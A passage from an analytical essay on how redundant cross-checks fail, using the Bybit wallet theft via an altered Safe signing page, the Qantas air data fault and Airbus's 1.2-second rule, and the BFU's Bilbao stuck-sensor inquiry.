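Investigators hired by Bybit traced the theft to Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the code of the web page where the approvers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction the approvers signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The altered code activated only for particular wallets, including Bybit's, so other customers had no reason to notice anything.

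More approvers would not have helped if they had used the same page. The approvers needed to see the transaction through software that did not depend on Safe's website. Their signing devices offered a separate view, but showed technical data that was hard to interpret instead of a readable description. Safe responded by rebuilding its systems and replacing its access credentials. This makes the same intrusion harder to repeat, but approvers still depend on one display unless they check transactions elsewhere.

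### Failures without a success rate

Records like these show how cross-checking fails, but seldom how often. Nobody investigates a flight that continues normally after two good sensors override a bad one. A certificate authority that refuses a request may not know whether it stopped a hijack or met an ordinary network fault. Researchers who attack vehicles in the laboratory can report a success rate because they decide how many attempts to make, but the number of failed attempts at real thefts is unknown.

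The Qantas investigation is unusual because it gives figures for both failures and normal use. The unit's fault had appeared three times in over 128 million hours of operation, and only one of those made an aircraft pitch down. That was also the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the weakness in Airbus's rule had affected an aircraft's flight path. Accidental spikes with the timing that defeats the rule are therefore very rare. But the figures don't measure how well the rule would resist an attacker, because someone who knew about the 1.2-second interval and could send false data could produce that timing on every attempt.

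After the Bilbao incident, the BFU tried to find out how often sensors get stuck. Several sources gave it analyses of airlines' flight data, but their methods differed and the BFU did not fully know them. When it published the interim report, it was still working out how likely a similar incident was.
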